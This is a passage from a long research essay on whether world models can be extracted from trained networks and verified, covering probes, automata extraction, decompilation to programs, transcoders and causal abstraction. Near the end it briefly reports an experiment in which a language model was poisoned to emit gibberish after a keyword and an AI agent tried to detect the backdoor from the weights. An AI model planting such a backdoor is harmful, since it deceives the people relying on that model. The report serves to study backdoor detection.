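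Nonlinear probes could read the board from the activations. At the best layer they got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, got at least 20% wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then reached 99.6% accuracy with a linear probe by replacing the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", from the viewpoint of the player about to move. Whether a disc is black depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is, and no linear function can compute that combination. Extracting a model therefore requires finding the variables the network uses, which may not be the obvious human ones.

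A successful probe still shows only a correlation. A probe might read the time of day from a warehouse robot's vision network, because the light changes, even if the time has no effect on how the robot drives. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also urge researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from finding information in a network.

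An intervention is stronger evidence because it tests whether the network uses the information. Li and colleagues altered Othello-GPT's activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then ran the rest of the network. If the network uses the board information, it should then predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. By this standard, it made an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game can produce, which therefore can't have been in the training data, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got equally good results just by adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, and could also erase a disc.

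### Many local rules

A verifier first needs a state with a defined meaning, and Othello-GPT's board is one. The rule for how a move changes the board is harder to find. Othello-GPT can't update the board after every move for a whole game, as a person would, because a game has up to 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. It has to work out the board from the full list of moves each time.

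Interpretability researchers who traced this calculation in 2024 found many narrow rules, each covering a small part of the board. One neuron, for example, responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards one owner. The rule doesn't apply elsewhere on the board, and it sometimes fires when it shouldn't, but later layers then correct the mistake. Other neurons detect about three quarters of the 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal. The researchers couldn't rule out a more compact algorithm alongside these rules, but their best guess was that the network has none. Nanda and colleagues had already noticed that in the second half of a game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the complete board appears.

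These findings are compatible with the result of the editing test. Othello-GPT computes the board state and uses it, but a faithful copy of its method would be a long list of rules and corrections, even though a programmer can write the rules of Othello in a few lines.

### A street map of New York

Making legal moves is a weak test of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns of 1,000 rows each. A program that picks a column at random, without keeping track of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

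Their own tests apply to any world that a finite automaton can describe. A finite automaton is a list of states and a table of which state follows each move. The Myhill–Nerode theorem implies that any two states in the smallest such automaton differ in which sequences of moves can follow. This gives two tests. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks that the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes histories that lead to different states and checks that the network allows the continuations that distinguish them.

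Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan, based on records of taxi rides. One network learned from the shortest routes between intersections, another from random walks through the streets.

| Measure | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
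| Compression test (perfect score 1) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction test, recall (perfect score 1) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced at random | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced at random | 0% | 74% |

The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys. But replacing 1% of its turns with other legal turns cut its share of valid routes to 69%.

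The network that learned from random walks handled detours much better, but its map was still incoherent. The street map the researchers reconstructed from its routes had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Real routes with the same rate of random errors produced a map much closer to the true one, so occasional slips don't explain the incoherence. A probe could therefore locate the car almost perfectly even though the network had no usable map of which street leads where.

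The compression test is strict, because a pair of histories fails if the network accepts even one continuation after the first but not after the second. A network can evidently fail the test often and still navigate well. But a proof requires this strictness, because a state by definition makes the earlier history irrelevant.

The training data made a large difference. In Othello, too, a network that learned from random games did well on both tests, while one that learned from championship games did poorly. Experts rarely reach most positions, just as the warehouse robot rarely visited the shortcut. Random exploration would help fill such gaps, but it could be dangerous for a warehouse robot to take random actions near people.

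### Orbits without Newton's law

A year later, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for a law of physics. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit). Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses to them. Isaac Newton explained them with a force that also applies to other problems:

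F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

The inductive bias probe tests how a network generalises from a little new data. The researchers made 100 small datasets, each pairing orbits with a different simple function of the true masses, positions and velocities. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each dataset and checked whether the copies gave similar answers for orbits in similar states. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

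They also fine-tuned the network to predict the force itself and searched for the formula that best matched its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out both the distance and the other mass. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from a comparison model that had access to the true state.

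The experiment shows that fine-tuning did not build on Newton's variables, but not that the network lacks them. Still, the result matches what the same researchers found in Othello. When they fine-tuned a network to output the board, it often got discs wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. Training a network to predict the next move does little to make it distinguish between boards that allow the same moves. This could be a serious problem for a verifier, because a robot with worn brakes can take all the same actions as one with new brakes, and the two differ only in what happens next.

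Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the design of the network. The original had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins with unrelated codes, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. A linear probe for position reached an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to keep errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the network could see:

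- With 100 positions, probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9).
- With only the last two positions, probes could read the force almost perfectly (0.999), but the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

The network with the longer context also predicted orbits more accurately, so training for accuracy alone would favour Kepler's method. Ellipses are adequate for an undisturbed planet, but a verifier that has to predict what happens when a spacecraft fires its engine needs a model of forces.

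This is good evidence that small design choices can change which model a network learns. But Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's equations need only two. Their task was also easier, with a single planet and a sun of fixed mass. Because their evidence comes from probes, it shows that the network represents the force, not that it contains the equation in readable form.

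### World models in a separate module

Some AI systems have a world model as a separate component, so nobody has to search for it. MuZero, the game-playing system from davidad's example, turns its observations into an internal state z. A dynamics network g then calculates the next internal state and the reward u for any action a:

(z′, u) = g(z, a).

MuZero's learned model has the form of a transition function, but *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), the paper that introduced MuZero, says the model's internal state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". Training only requires the model to predict rewards, the value of positions and the system's own choice of moves.

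de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, found that the states MuZero imagines for a series of actions can drift away from the states it computes from the real observations. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured the consequences in two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. The model predicted rewards well over a step or two, but its errors grew over longer sequences, even for MuZero's own policy. They were larger for sequences of actions that MuZero was unlikely to choose.

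They then had a search algorithm plan with the model, but without the learned move probabilities that normally guide MuZero's search. The search failed completely in Breakout and in Lunar Lander, where the task is to land a spacecraft, although it worked with the true rules. MuZero plays well partly because the move probabilities keep its search in areas where the model is accurate. This doesn't help a verifier that uses the model to evaluate other policies. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) also found the dynamics network inaccurate, though less so in board games than in Atari games, and that MuZero's planning can correct some of the errors.

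The Dreamer systems learn a compressed internal state, in part by reconstructing their input images, and train their policy on predicted sequences of these states. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) argues that helping an agent to act is a stronger test of a world model than realistic images or successful probes. Dreamer does well on this test, including on real robots.

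However, an agent can pass that test with a poor model. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained five agents of this general kind, froze their world models, and trained a new policy from scratch inside each one. They tested the new policies in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21.

| Agent | Score of the original policy | Score of the new policy |
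|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Inside the frozen models, the ball sometimes vanished or changed direction for no reason. Lu and colleagues trained only one copy of each agent, so the exact scores are uncertain. But for each of the four agents they tested more widely, the new policies also did worse in at least 22 of 26 Atari games. The new policies may have done worse because the original agents kept correcting their models with fresh experience, so the models only had to be accurate near the current policy. Experiments that froze the models earlier in training partly supported this explanation.

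The ball takes up only a few pixels, so a model can fail to represent it and still reconstruct most of the picture. Extra training on the ball's part of the image improved the results for four of the five designs, though none came close to a perfect score. A model can fail to represent rare collisions in the same way, and targeting the extra training requires people to know in advance what matters.

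Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested the transition law directly. They call a model faithful if

f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

for every state s and action a, and if r gives different states different codes. Here f is the real dynamics, r translates real states into the model's internal code, and f̂ is the learned dynamics. This resembles the condition for a sound abstraction, except that the two sides must match exactly.

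One study tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and a third design on a pendulum, a two-jointed arm, and a cart that has to balance a pole. None of the models was faithful, though DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards despite poor predictions. When trained on images of the cart, all three designs drifted off the true path within 0.6 seconds of simulated time. Probes could read positions well but speeds less well, which is a problem for calculating braking distances because they depend on speed.

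In a separate check, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider added noise to the transitions of a perfect simulator of the cart. The predictions and the agent's reward got worse, but probes still decoded every state perfectly, so a perfect probe result is no evidence that the transitions are right.

### Does coherence improve with scale?

Vafa and colleagues also tested language models in 2024, with puzzles about seating three people in three chairs. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on the compression test, below the weaker GPT-3.5 at 0.33. On the test of telling different situations apart, GPT-4 scored 0.56 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.18. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised Llama 3's compression score from 0.18 to 0.25 and its score for telling situations apart from 0.23 to 0.57. The largest Qwen model had the best compression score, 0.53. Larger models were often more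 coherent, but not reliably. All of these models are far behind those of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of how coherent current models are.

More recent work shows that accuracy improves with scale. *From Word to World* (2025) trained language models on 1,000 to 160,000 recorded sequences to predict what happens next in text-based environments. In highly structured environments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters captured the main transitions, and larger models improved little on it. In more open-ended environments, accuracy kept rising with more data and larger models. The models also still performed well in a simulated household when the layout or room types changed. This is encouraging, but the scaling results measure single-step accuracy, which was also almost perfect in the taxi networks.

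*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the Othello work with seven model families, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and reported more direct evidence for an internal board than earlier work had. The evidence is less favourable for video generators. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider cite work by Motamed and colleagues in which models that produced highly realistic video still broke basic physical principles.

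A network's size may matter less than its data and input format. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, widening the network's internal codes beyond a small size barely improved its map of space, while using fewer, larger bins improved it greatly. More data also helped, with diminishing returns.

### An optimistic and a sceptical reading

An optimist can point out that Othello-GPT developed a representation of the board from lists of moves alone, and that many of the failures had causes people could fix. Training on random walks produced a better map than training on shortest routes, continuous coordinates and a short memory led a network to represent Newton's force, and extra training on the ball improved results in Pong. If such fixes work more widely, developers could train networks to make extraction easier. The failures also don't contradict the theorem by Richens and colleagues, which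 covers only agents that succeed at a wide range of goals. A network that fails after one detour is not such an agent, and a more general successor might have to learn a better map.

A sceptic would reply that these fixes depended on already having a complete description of each world, which let researchers label the Othello squares, choose the right number of past positions and mark the ball. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that probes can only detect variables that somebody has thought of, and they regard automatically extracting simple laws from large general-purpose networks as an unsolved problem.

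For guaranteed-safe AI, the sceptic currently has the better case, because the clearest successes recovered states, while the transitions that networks learned were unreliable even for a pendulum. The optimist's best hope is that networks trained on broader data and tasks will do better. Researchers could test this by applying the compression, detour and frozen-model tests to today's frontier systems.

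## Can a trained network be rewritten as readable code?

Researchers have rewritten some small trained networks as short programs that give the same answers on every test. For large language models, they have only approximate descriptions of how the network produces particular outputs. A program would help a verifier more than a probe does, because the program contains the rule for computing the next state from the current one. But if the network was trained to choose actions, the program is a policy, and it describes the world only as far as the task required.

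### Automata from questions

The oldest approach produces a finite automaton, a table of states and the moves between them. Barez and colleagues connect current research on the circuits inside language models with work from the 1990s that extracted automata from recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, called its hidden state, after each one.

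Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, finds the smallest automaton that matches a "teacher", provided the teacher can answer two kinds of query. In a membership query, the algorithm submits a sequence and the teacher classifies it. In an equivalence query, the algorithm proposes an automaton, and if it is wrong, the teacher must supply a counterexample, which is a sequence the automaton classifies incorrectly.

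Suppose a network has learned to track a warehouse gate. The gate starts closed, each press of a button switches it, and waiting changes nothing. L* needs five membership queries:

| Sequence | The network's answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Closed |
| Press | Open |
| Wait | Closed |
| Press, press | Closed |
| Press, wait | Open |

1. The first three answers show that a press leads to a new state, while waiting seems to lead back to the start. There are now two states, "closed" and "open".
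2. The last two answers extend the new state by each symbol. Both match a state already on the list, so the table is complete.
3. L* proposes an automaton in which a press switches the state and a wait leaves it alone. If the teacher accepts, the extraction is finished.

Now suppose the network is flawed and always outputs "closed" from the second press on. The five answers are the same as before, so L* proposes the same automaton. This time the teacher returns the counterexample "press, press, press", for which the automaton outputs "open" and the network "closed". L* then also compares sequences by what happens after one more press. A press opens the gate from the start but not after two presses, so these are different states. The new automaton has a third state, "stuck", and describes the network correctly, including its flaw.

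The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of states, but *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) explains that equivalence queries are difficult to answer. Running the network is enough to answer a membership query, but an equivalence query requires checking that the automaton matches the network on infinitely many sequences, which is intractable in general.

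In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) test approximately whether the automaton proposed by the L* algorithm matches the network. They build a second, cruder automaton by sorting the network's hidden states into groups, starting with a single group. They then explore the two automata side by side and run the network on any sequence where the two conflict. If L*'s automaton is wrong, the sequence is a counterexample, and if the cruder one is wrong, they split one of its groups. The process stops when the automata agree or time runs out. Agreement does not prove that either matches the network.

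The method worked well on networks that had learned something simple. In the largest case, Weiss and colleagues trained two-layer networks with a hidden size of 500 on random ten-state automata. The extracted automata also had ten states and agreed with the networks on at least 99.9% of test sequences, even when the sequences were 1,000 symbols long. An older method, which divides each hidden unit's range of values into intervals, often extracted automata with more than 60,000 states from the same networks, but these covered almost none of the long sequences.

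Two harder cases showed the limits of the approach. One network had learned to recognise balanced brackets, which no finite automaton can do for unlimited nesting. Each counterexample extended L*'s automaton by one level of nesting, and it had reached a depth of eight when time ran out. Another network recognised simple email addresses and had made no mistakes on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples, but the extraction quickly revealed that it wrongly accepted "25.net". After three minutes, L* proposed an automaton with 134 states that did little better than chance on the training examples. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe what this network had learned.

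Later work covers more kinds of automata and networks. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) handles inputs with infinitely many possible values, such as sensor readings. In *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, da Silva and Yovine (2026) extract grammars with nesting from transformers as well as recurrent networks. Such grammars suit the bracket problem. Their method replaces the equivalence query with random sampling, so it can miss rare errors. A verifier also needs probabilities, so *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes automata with numerical weights on their transitions as a layer between language models and verification tools.

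### From hidden states to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built MIPS, an automatic system that turns a recurrent network into a Python program. Tegmark is a co-author, and the work is a first step towards his and Omohundro's plan to replace networks with provable code. MIPS has four steps:

1. It searches for the smallest network that performs the task perfectly. At each step i, the network computes h_i = f(h_{i−1}, x_i) and y_i = g(h_i), where x is the input, h the hidden state and y the output.
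2. It simplifies the weights. Many sets of weights produce the same behaviour, and training arrives at one of them more or less by chance. MIPS changes the coordinates of the hidden state to get simpler weights, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of an integer.
3. It turns the hidden states into integers or bits. For example, the gaps between the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all multiples of 1.5, so these values can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.
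4. It writes f and g as lookup tables and searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce them.

In a network that had learned to add binary numbers, 10,000 recorded hidden states fell into four tight clusters, which MIPS represented as two bits, the output digit and the carry. In the resulting program, the output digit is 1 if an odd number of three bits (the two input digits and the previous carry) are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of them are. This is the ordinary method of addition with carrying. Michaud and colleagues then proved, with some manual work in the verification tool Dafny, that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly.

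MIPS solved 32 of 62 small tasks, such as adding up the last three numbers in a list. A task counted as solved if the program MIPS produced was 100% accurate. GPT-4 Turbo, as of January 2024, solved 30 when given three attempts at each task to write a program from example lists. MIPS alone solved 13 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and both failed on 19. Language models now write far better code, so the comparison is weak evidence of which approach would do better today.

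Three of the tasks that only MIPS solved involved Newton's laws of motion. This is encouraging for world models, especially because the much larger transformer trained on solar systems had not yielded Newton's law. But MIPS had exact integer data and searched for the smallest network that would work. Michaud and colleagues also dropped every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, so the score only measures how often MIPS could convert a network that had already learned its task perfectly.

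The networks were tiny, with none of the 62 tasks needing more than 81 hidden numbers and 16 needing only one. Even so, MIPS failed to recover programs for some tasks, such as finding the largest number seen so far. Sometimes the clusters were slightly blurred, which put a few wrong entries in the lookup table, so no simple formula fitted it. In other cases, such as finding the more common of two digits, the network stored its running result as a continuous quantity, so there were no clusters to find.

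### Decompiling transformers

MIPS works on recurrent networks, but today's language models are transformers. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates small transformers into a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP block, which processes each position separately.

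The first step is to translate the network exactly into a program. This requires replacing layer normalisation with a simpler linear operation, which can be done in some networks with almost no change in behaviour. The program has a variable for every route that information can take through the network, so the number of variables grows exponentially with the number of layers. It starts with two variables, one for the symbols and one for their positions. In each layer, every attention head adds a new version of each existing variable, and the MLP block adds one more variable. With four heads per layer, there are 11 variables after one layer, 56 after two and 281 after three. The smallest version of GPT-2, with 12 layers of 12 heads, would need almost 50 trillion.

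In the second step, Huang and colleagues shorten the program by cutting parts whose removal barely changes the output. They work a few layers at a time so that they never have to write out the full program. They then try to replace the remaining tables of numbers with standard operations, such as "find the same symbol earlier in the text". They count the result as faithful if, on at least 90% of inputs, it makes the same predictions as the network at every position that matters.

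The method often found a short program, such as one that counts open brackets, when the network also worked on inputs longer than those in training. It failed on networks that could not handle longer inputs. This suggests that networks that generalise well are also more readable, at least on simple formal tasks. However, a 90% match would be far too loose for a safety proof.

### Equations from parts of a network

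A physical world model needs equations as well as discrete rules. Symbolic regression searches for a formula that is simple and accurate, but the search becomes impractical with many variables. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez et al., 2020) uses a neural network to divide the problem into smaller ones.

In their graph network, each particle receives a "message", a list of numbers, from every other particle. One learned function computes the messages, and a second turns the sum of the messages each particle receives into that particle's acceleration. Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, with forces as the messages.

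During training, a penalty on large messages pushes most of the 100 numbers in each message towards zero. The researchers then fit a formula to each learned function separately, replace the functions with the formulas, and adjust the constants on the original data. If each of two functions has a billion candidate formulas, searching separately means considering two billion formulas, while a joint search would have to consider 10^18 combinations.

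They tried this on simulations of four or eight particles with known forces, including springs and gravity-like attraction. For an attraction that falls with the square of the distance r in three dimensions, the formula for one message component was

(0.021 Δx − 0.077 Δy) · m₂ / r³,

where Δx and Δy are distances along two axes and m₂ is the other particle's mass. This is a mixture of two components of the true force, since each component is proportional to m₂ times the distance along its axis, divided by r³. The network had no reason to use the same axes as the researchers.

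The messages were readable only because the researchers had limited their size. Without any limit, the main message components had almost no linear relation to the true forces (R² at most 0.036). The penalty raised R² to at least 0.977 for springs and gravity-like forces but left it near zero for charged particles. Restricting messages to exactly two or three numbers, to match the dimensions of space, gave an R² of at least 0.947 in every case. This restriction relied on knowing the number of dimensions in advance, and the two-position network that represented Newton's force also relied on prior knowledge of the answer.

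The largest test had no known answer. Cranmer and colleagues took a simulation of the universe with 215,854 dark matter halos, clumps whose gravity gathers ordinary matter into galaxies. The task was to predict how much denser than average each halo's surroundings are. For a halo of mass M, the extracted formula was

δ = C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃M),

where the Cs are fitted constants and e adds up contributions from nearby halos that grow with their mass and shrink with their distance. Its average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula that scientists had designed by hand.

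They then repeated the procedure without the 20% of halos in the densest surroundings and tested the resulting network and formula on those halos. The network's error rose from 0.063 on its training data to 0.142 on the dense halos, while the formula's rose only from 0.081 to 0.089. The formula was therefore somewhat less accurate than the network on familiar cases but much more accurate on unfamiliar ones. This is the best evidence so far that extraction can produce knowledge nobody had written down, in a form that generalizes better than the network. But it is a single case, and the reported error is an average, which doesn't limit the error in the worst case.

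### Networks trained to be readable

In ordinary language models, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, and a single concept is spread over many neurons. A common explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to prevent this by giving each neuron very few connections. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in their sparsest models.

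The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as possible, fixing each deleted part at its average value, leaving a small circuit. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks of similar ability. The one for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer detects the opening mark and its type, and an attention head later copies the type to the end of the string. Deleting only the circuit's nodes ruined the network's performance on the task.

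Another circuit determines whether to close one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. It did, both in this network and in ordinary networks of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure on new inputs is stronger evidence of understanding than matching the network's behavior on old ones, and a verifier needs this kind of knowledge.

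But each of these circuits handles only a single two-way choice, and Gao and colleagues fully interpreted only three of them, which took about a day each. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of equal ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect such models ever to reach the frontier. They also made a first attempt to link a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, so that people could study the readable model instead. Changing the "quotation mark" signal in the sparse model also changed the ordinary model's choice, though a second test had a weaker effect.

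*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

### Replacing parts of a large model

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic left the original network unchanged and trained a readable substitute for its MLP blocks. The substitute, called a "cross-layer transcoder", is a set of millions of features, of which only a hundred or so are active at any point in the text. They trained it to reproduce the output of the original blocks, with a penalty for features being active too often. Many of the features correspond to concepts that people can name.

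To explain one output, the researchers draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature influences later features and the final word. For example, after "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model has to complete the acronym with "DAG". The graph shows features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activating others that make the corresponding first letters more likely, and these together make "DAG" more likely. The full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers keep only the most influential part. They then suppress or strengthen features in the original model to check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

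The substitute keeps only part of the original's behaviour. With ten million features, it predicted the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the original, an 18-layer model, on half of the test prompts. Agreement on ordinary text is probably higher, because the test used only prompts where the original predicted the correct token with a probability below 80%. The average error in reproducing the MLP outputs was about 11.5% for this model and 21.7% for the much larger Claude 3.5 Haiku, even with 30 million features.

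An attribution graph avoids these mismatches by adding the missing amounts back as unexplained "error nodes", so it matches the original exactly on the one prompt it describes. It may not apply to other prompts. Even on that prompt, when a feature was changed, the effects matched those in the original reasonably well one layer later but diverged quickly over further layers. The graphs also take as given which tokens each attention head attends to. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question correctly, the graph shows that it copied the letter B but not why it copied B rather than another letter.

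### Why conversion stops

The methods that keep nearly all of a network's behaviour work only on small or specially structured networks.

| Method | Largest success | How closely the readable version matches |
|---|---|---|
| L* | Recurrent networks with hidden size 500 that had learned ten-state automata | At least 99.9% of test sequences |
| MIPS | Recurrent networks with at most 81 hidden numbers | 100% accuracy on solved tasks |
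| Decompiling to RASP | Small transformers on formal tasks | At least 90% of inputs |
| Symbolic regression | A graph network for 215,854 halos | Slightly worse on familiar data, better on new data |
| Transcoders | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Partial; half of the selected next tokens in a smaller model |

Size is one reason. MIPS tries every way of assigning clusters to bits, and there are 40,320 ways for three bits and about 21 trillion for four. L* scales better, but the number of states grows very quickly in a realistic world, as the simulated vehicle's 216,000 cells showed. Better search could raise these limits, and the RASP method already avoids writing out its enormous program by removing parts as it goes.

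A second obstacle is that concepts share neurons. Sparse training reduces this sharing but requires a very large amount of computation. Transcoders separate the concepts, though they leave part of the network's computation unexplained. Adding features to a transcoder shrinks the unexplained part but also tends to split concepts into narrower ones. For example, Ameisen and colleagues found no single feature in Haiku for producing the word "during", only many features that each covered some of the contexts.

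The third obstacle is that the network may not contain a short program. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, some features compute that the sum ends in 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9, while others estimate its size. The model combines many such heuristics, and almost no feature represents the full answer until the last layers. A faithful translation would be a long list of partial rules, much like the rules Othello-GPT uses to compute the board state.

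This hardly matters for addition, because anyone who needs a verified adder can write one in a few lines. It matters more for tasks where nobody knows a short program, such as recognising handwritten digits, because people would then have to audit the long list itself. Extraction is therefore most useful where a short rule exists but people haven't found it yet, as with the dark matter formula. Nobody knows how much of what large networks have learned is of this kind. Gao and colleagues allow that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

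### Have AI agents moved the limit?

AI agents can now do much of the work of interpreting a network. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), agents proposed competing explanations of a feature and tested them on new prompts. The resulting explanations were better than labels written in one attempt. This method speeds up labeling features but doesn't turn them into a program.

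A more striking result came from the Alan Turing Institute in November 2026. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave two agents, based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a network that plays a simplified version of the video game Breakout. The agents could analyse the network's 20,486 weights with Python but could not run the network. Within about six minutes, each had written a Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

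However, Astra had written this network's weights directly instead of training it, in effect designing a strategy and translating it into numbers. Only 815 of the weights were nonzero, whereas a network trained on the same game uses nearly all of its weights. The agents recovered a program that another AI had put into the network, which is much easier than finding one in a trained network.

The recovered program also shows how little of a world model a good policy may contain. It predicts where the ball will land after bouncing off the walls and moves the paddle there. It ignores the bricks, although breaking them is the point of the game. The program could therefore provide some information for verification about how the ball moves, but none about what happens when the ball hits a brick.

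Astra did less well on trained networks. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games and asked Astra to describe each game from the weights. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes in every run but wrongly described the player as catching a mole by stepping on it, when the player has to stand still to strike. In another game, it never identified that the spaceship fires the bullets. It did once infer from the weights that "up" and "down" fire shots. As with probes, objects' positions were easier to recover than the rules for how they change.

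The comparison isn't quite fair, because Astra had no tools for the trained networks, while the agents in the Breakout experiment had Python. Goworek and colleagues report no attempt to decompile a trained game network with the same tools. That experiment would need few resources and would be informative, especially if the agents could also run the network and test their hypotheses.

They also tested whether an AI that writes weights fails at a task without an obvious program. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits were right about 50% of the time. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit was right 82% of the time, and a trained network of the same size was right 97% of the time. Astra wrote its networks without seeing any images, so the gap partly reflects missing data. But the gap also fits the view that some of what a network learns in training is hard to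 state as rules, even for an AI that knows what digits look like.

Language models were harder still. Goworek and colleagues trained two models with 190 million parameters and poisoned one to produce gibberish after a particular keyword. Reading only the weights, Astra identified the poisoned model in all ten runs when the poison had been present throughout training. When the poison was added after training, Astra identified the model in seven of ten runs, which is not clearly better than chance. It never found the keyword or described what the keyword did.

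## Can an extracted model be proved to match its source and the world?

If an AI agent rewrites a trained network as a short program, the program may match the network or it may match the world, and a verifier needs it to match the world. A perfect copy of the warehouse robot's learned model, for example, would still predict that the shortcut is safe.

Matching the network can still be a useful step toward matching the world. If an extracted collision probability is within 0.0001 of the network's prediction, and that prediction is within 0.0002 of the truth, the extracted value is within 0.0003 of the truth. Most interpretability research deals only with the first error, between the extracted value and the network's prediction.

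### Swapping activations between two runs

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed causal abstraction, a framework that defines when a simple algorithm matches a network. Changing a variable in the algorithm must have the same effect as changing the corresponding activations in the network. This resembles the definition of a sound abstraction, with the network in place of the world.

Researchers use interchange interventions to test whether an extracted algorithm matches its source network. They run the network on two inputs, copy the activations thought to hold a variable from the second run into the first, and compare the output with the algorithm's prediction.

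Suppose a network decides whether a robot should brake, given its speed, the floor's condition and the distance to the nearest worker. The proposed algorithm calculates the braking distance from the speed and the floor's condition, then brakes if the worker is closer than that.

| Run | Braking distance | Distance to worker | Algorithm's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input: slow, dry floor | 1 m | 3 m | Drive on |
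| Second input: fast, wet floor | 4 m | 10 m | Drive on |
| First input, with the braking distance from the second | 4 m | 3 m | Brake |

The robot drives on in both original runs. If it brakes after researchers copy activations from one run into the other, that is good evidence that those activations hold the braking distance and that the network uses it. Ten speeds, two floor conditions and 20 distances give only 400 inputs, so researchers could try all 160,000 ordered pairs and prove the match. If the network takes camera images, they can try only a sample of pairs.

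Even a perfect score does not identify a single explanation, because several different algorithms can pass on the same network. Nor does it show that the algorithm is right about the real floor. If the network has learned that water adds 20% to the braking distance when water actually doubles it, the matching algorithm contains the same mistake.

### Shorter proofs from better explanations

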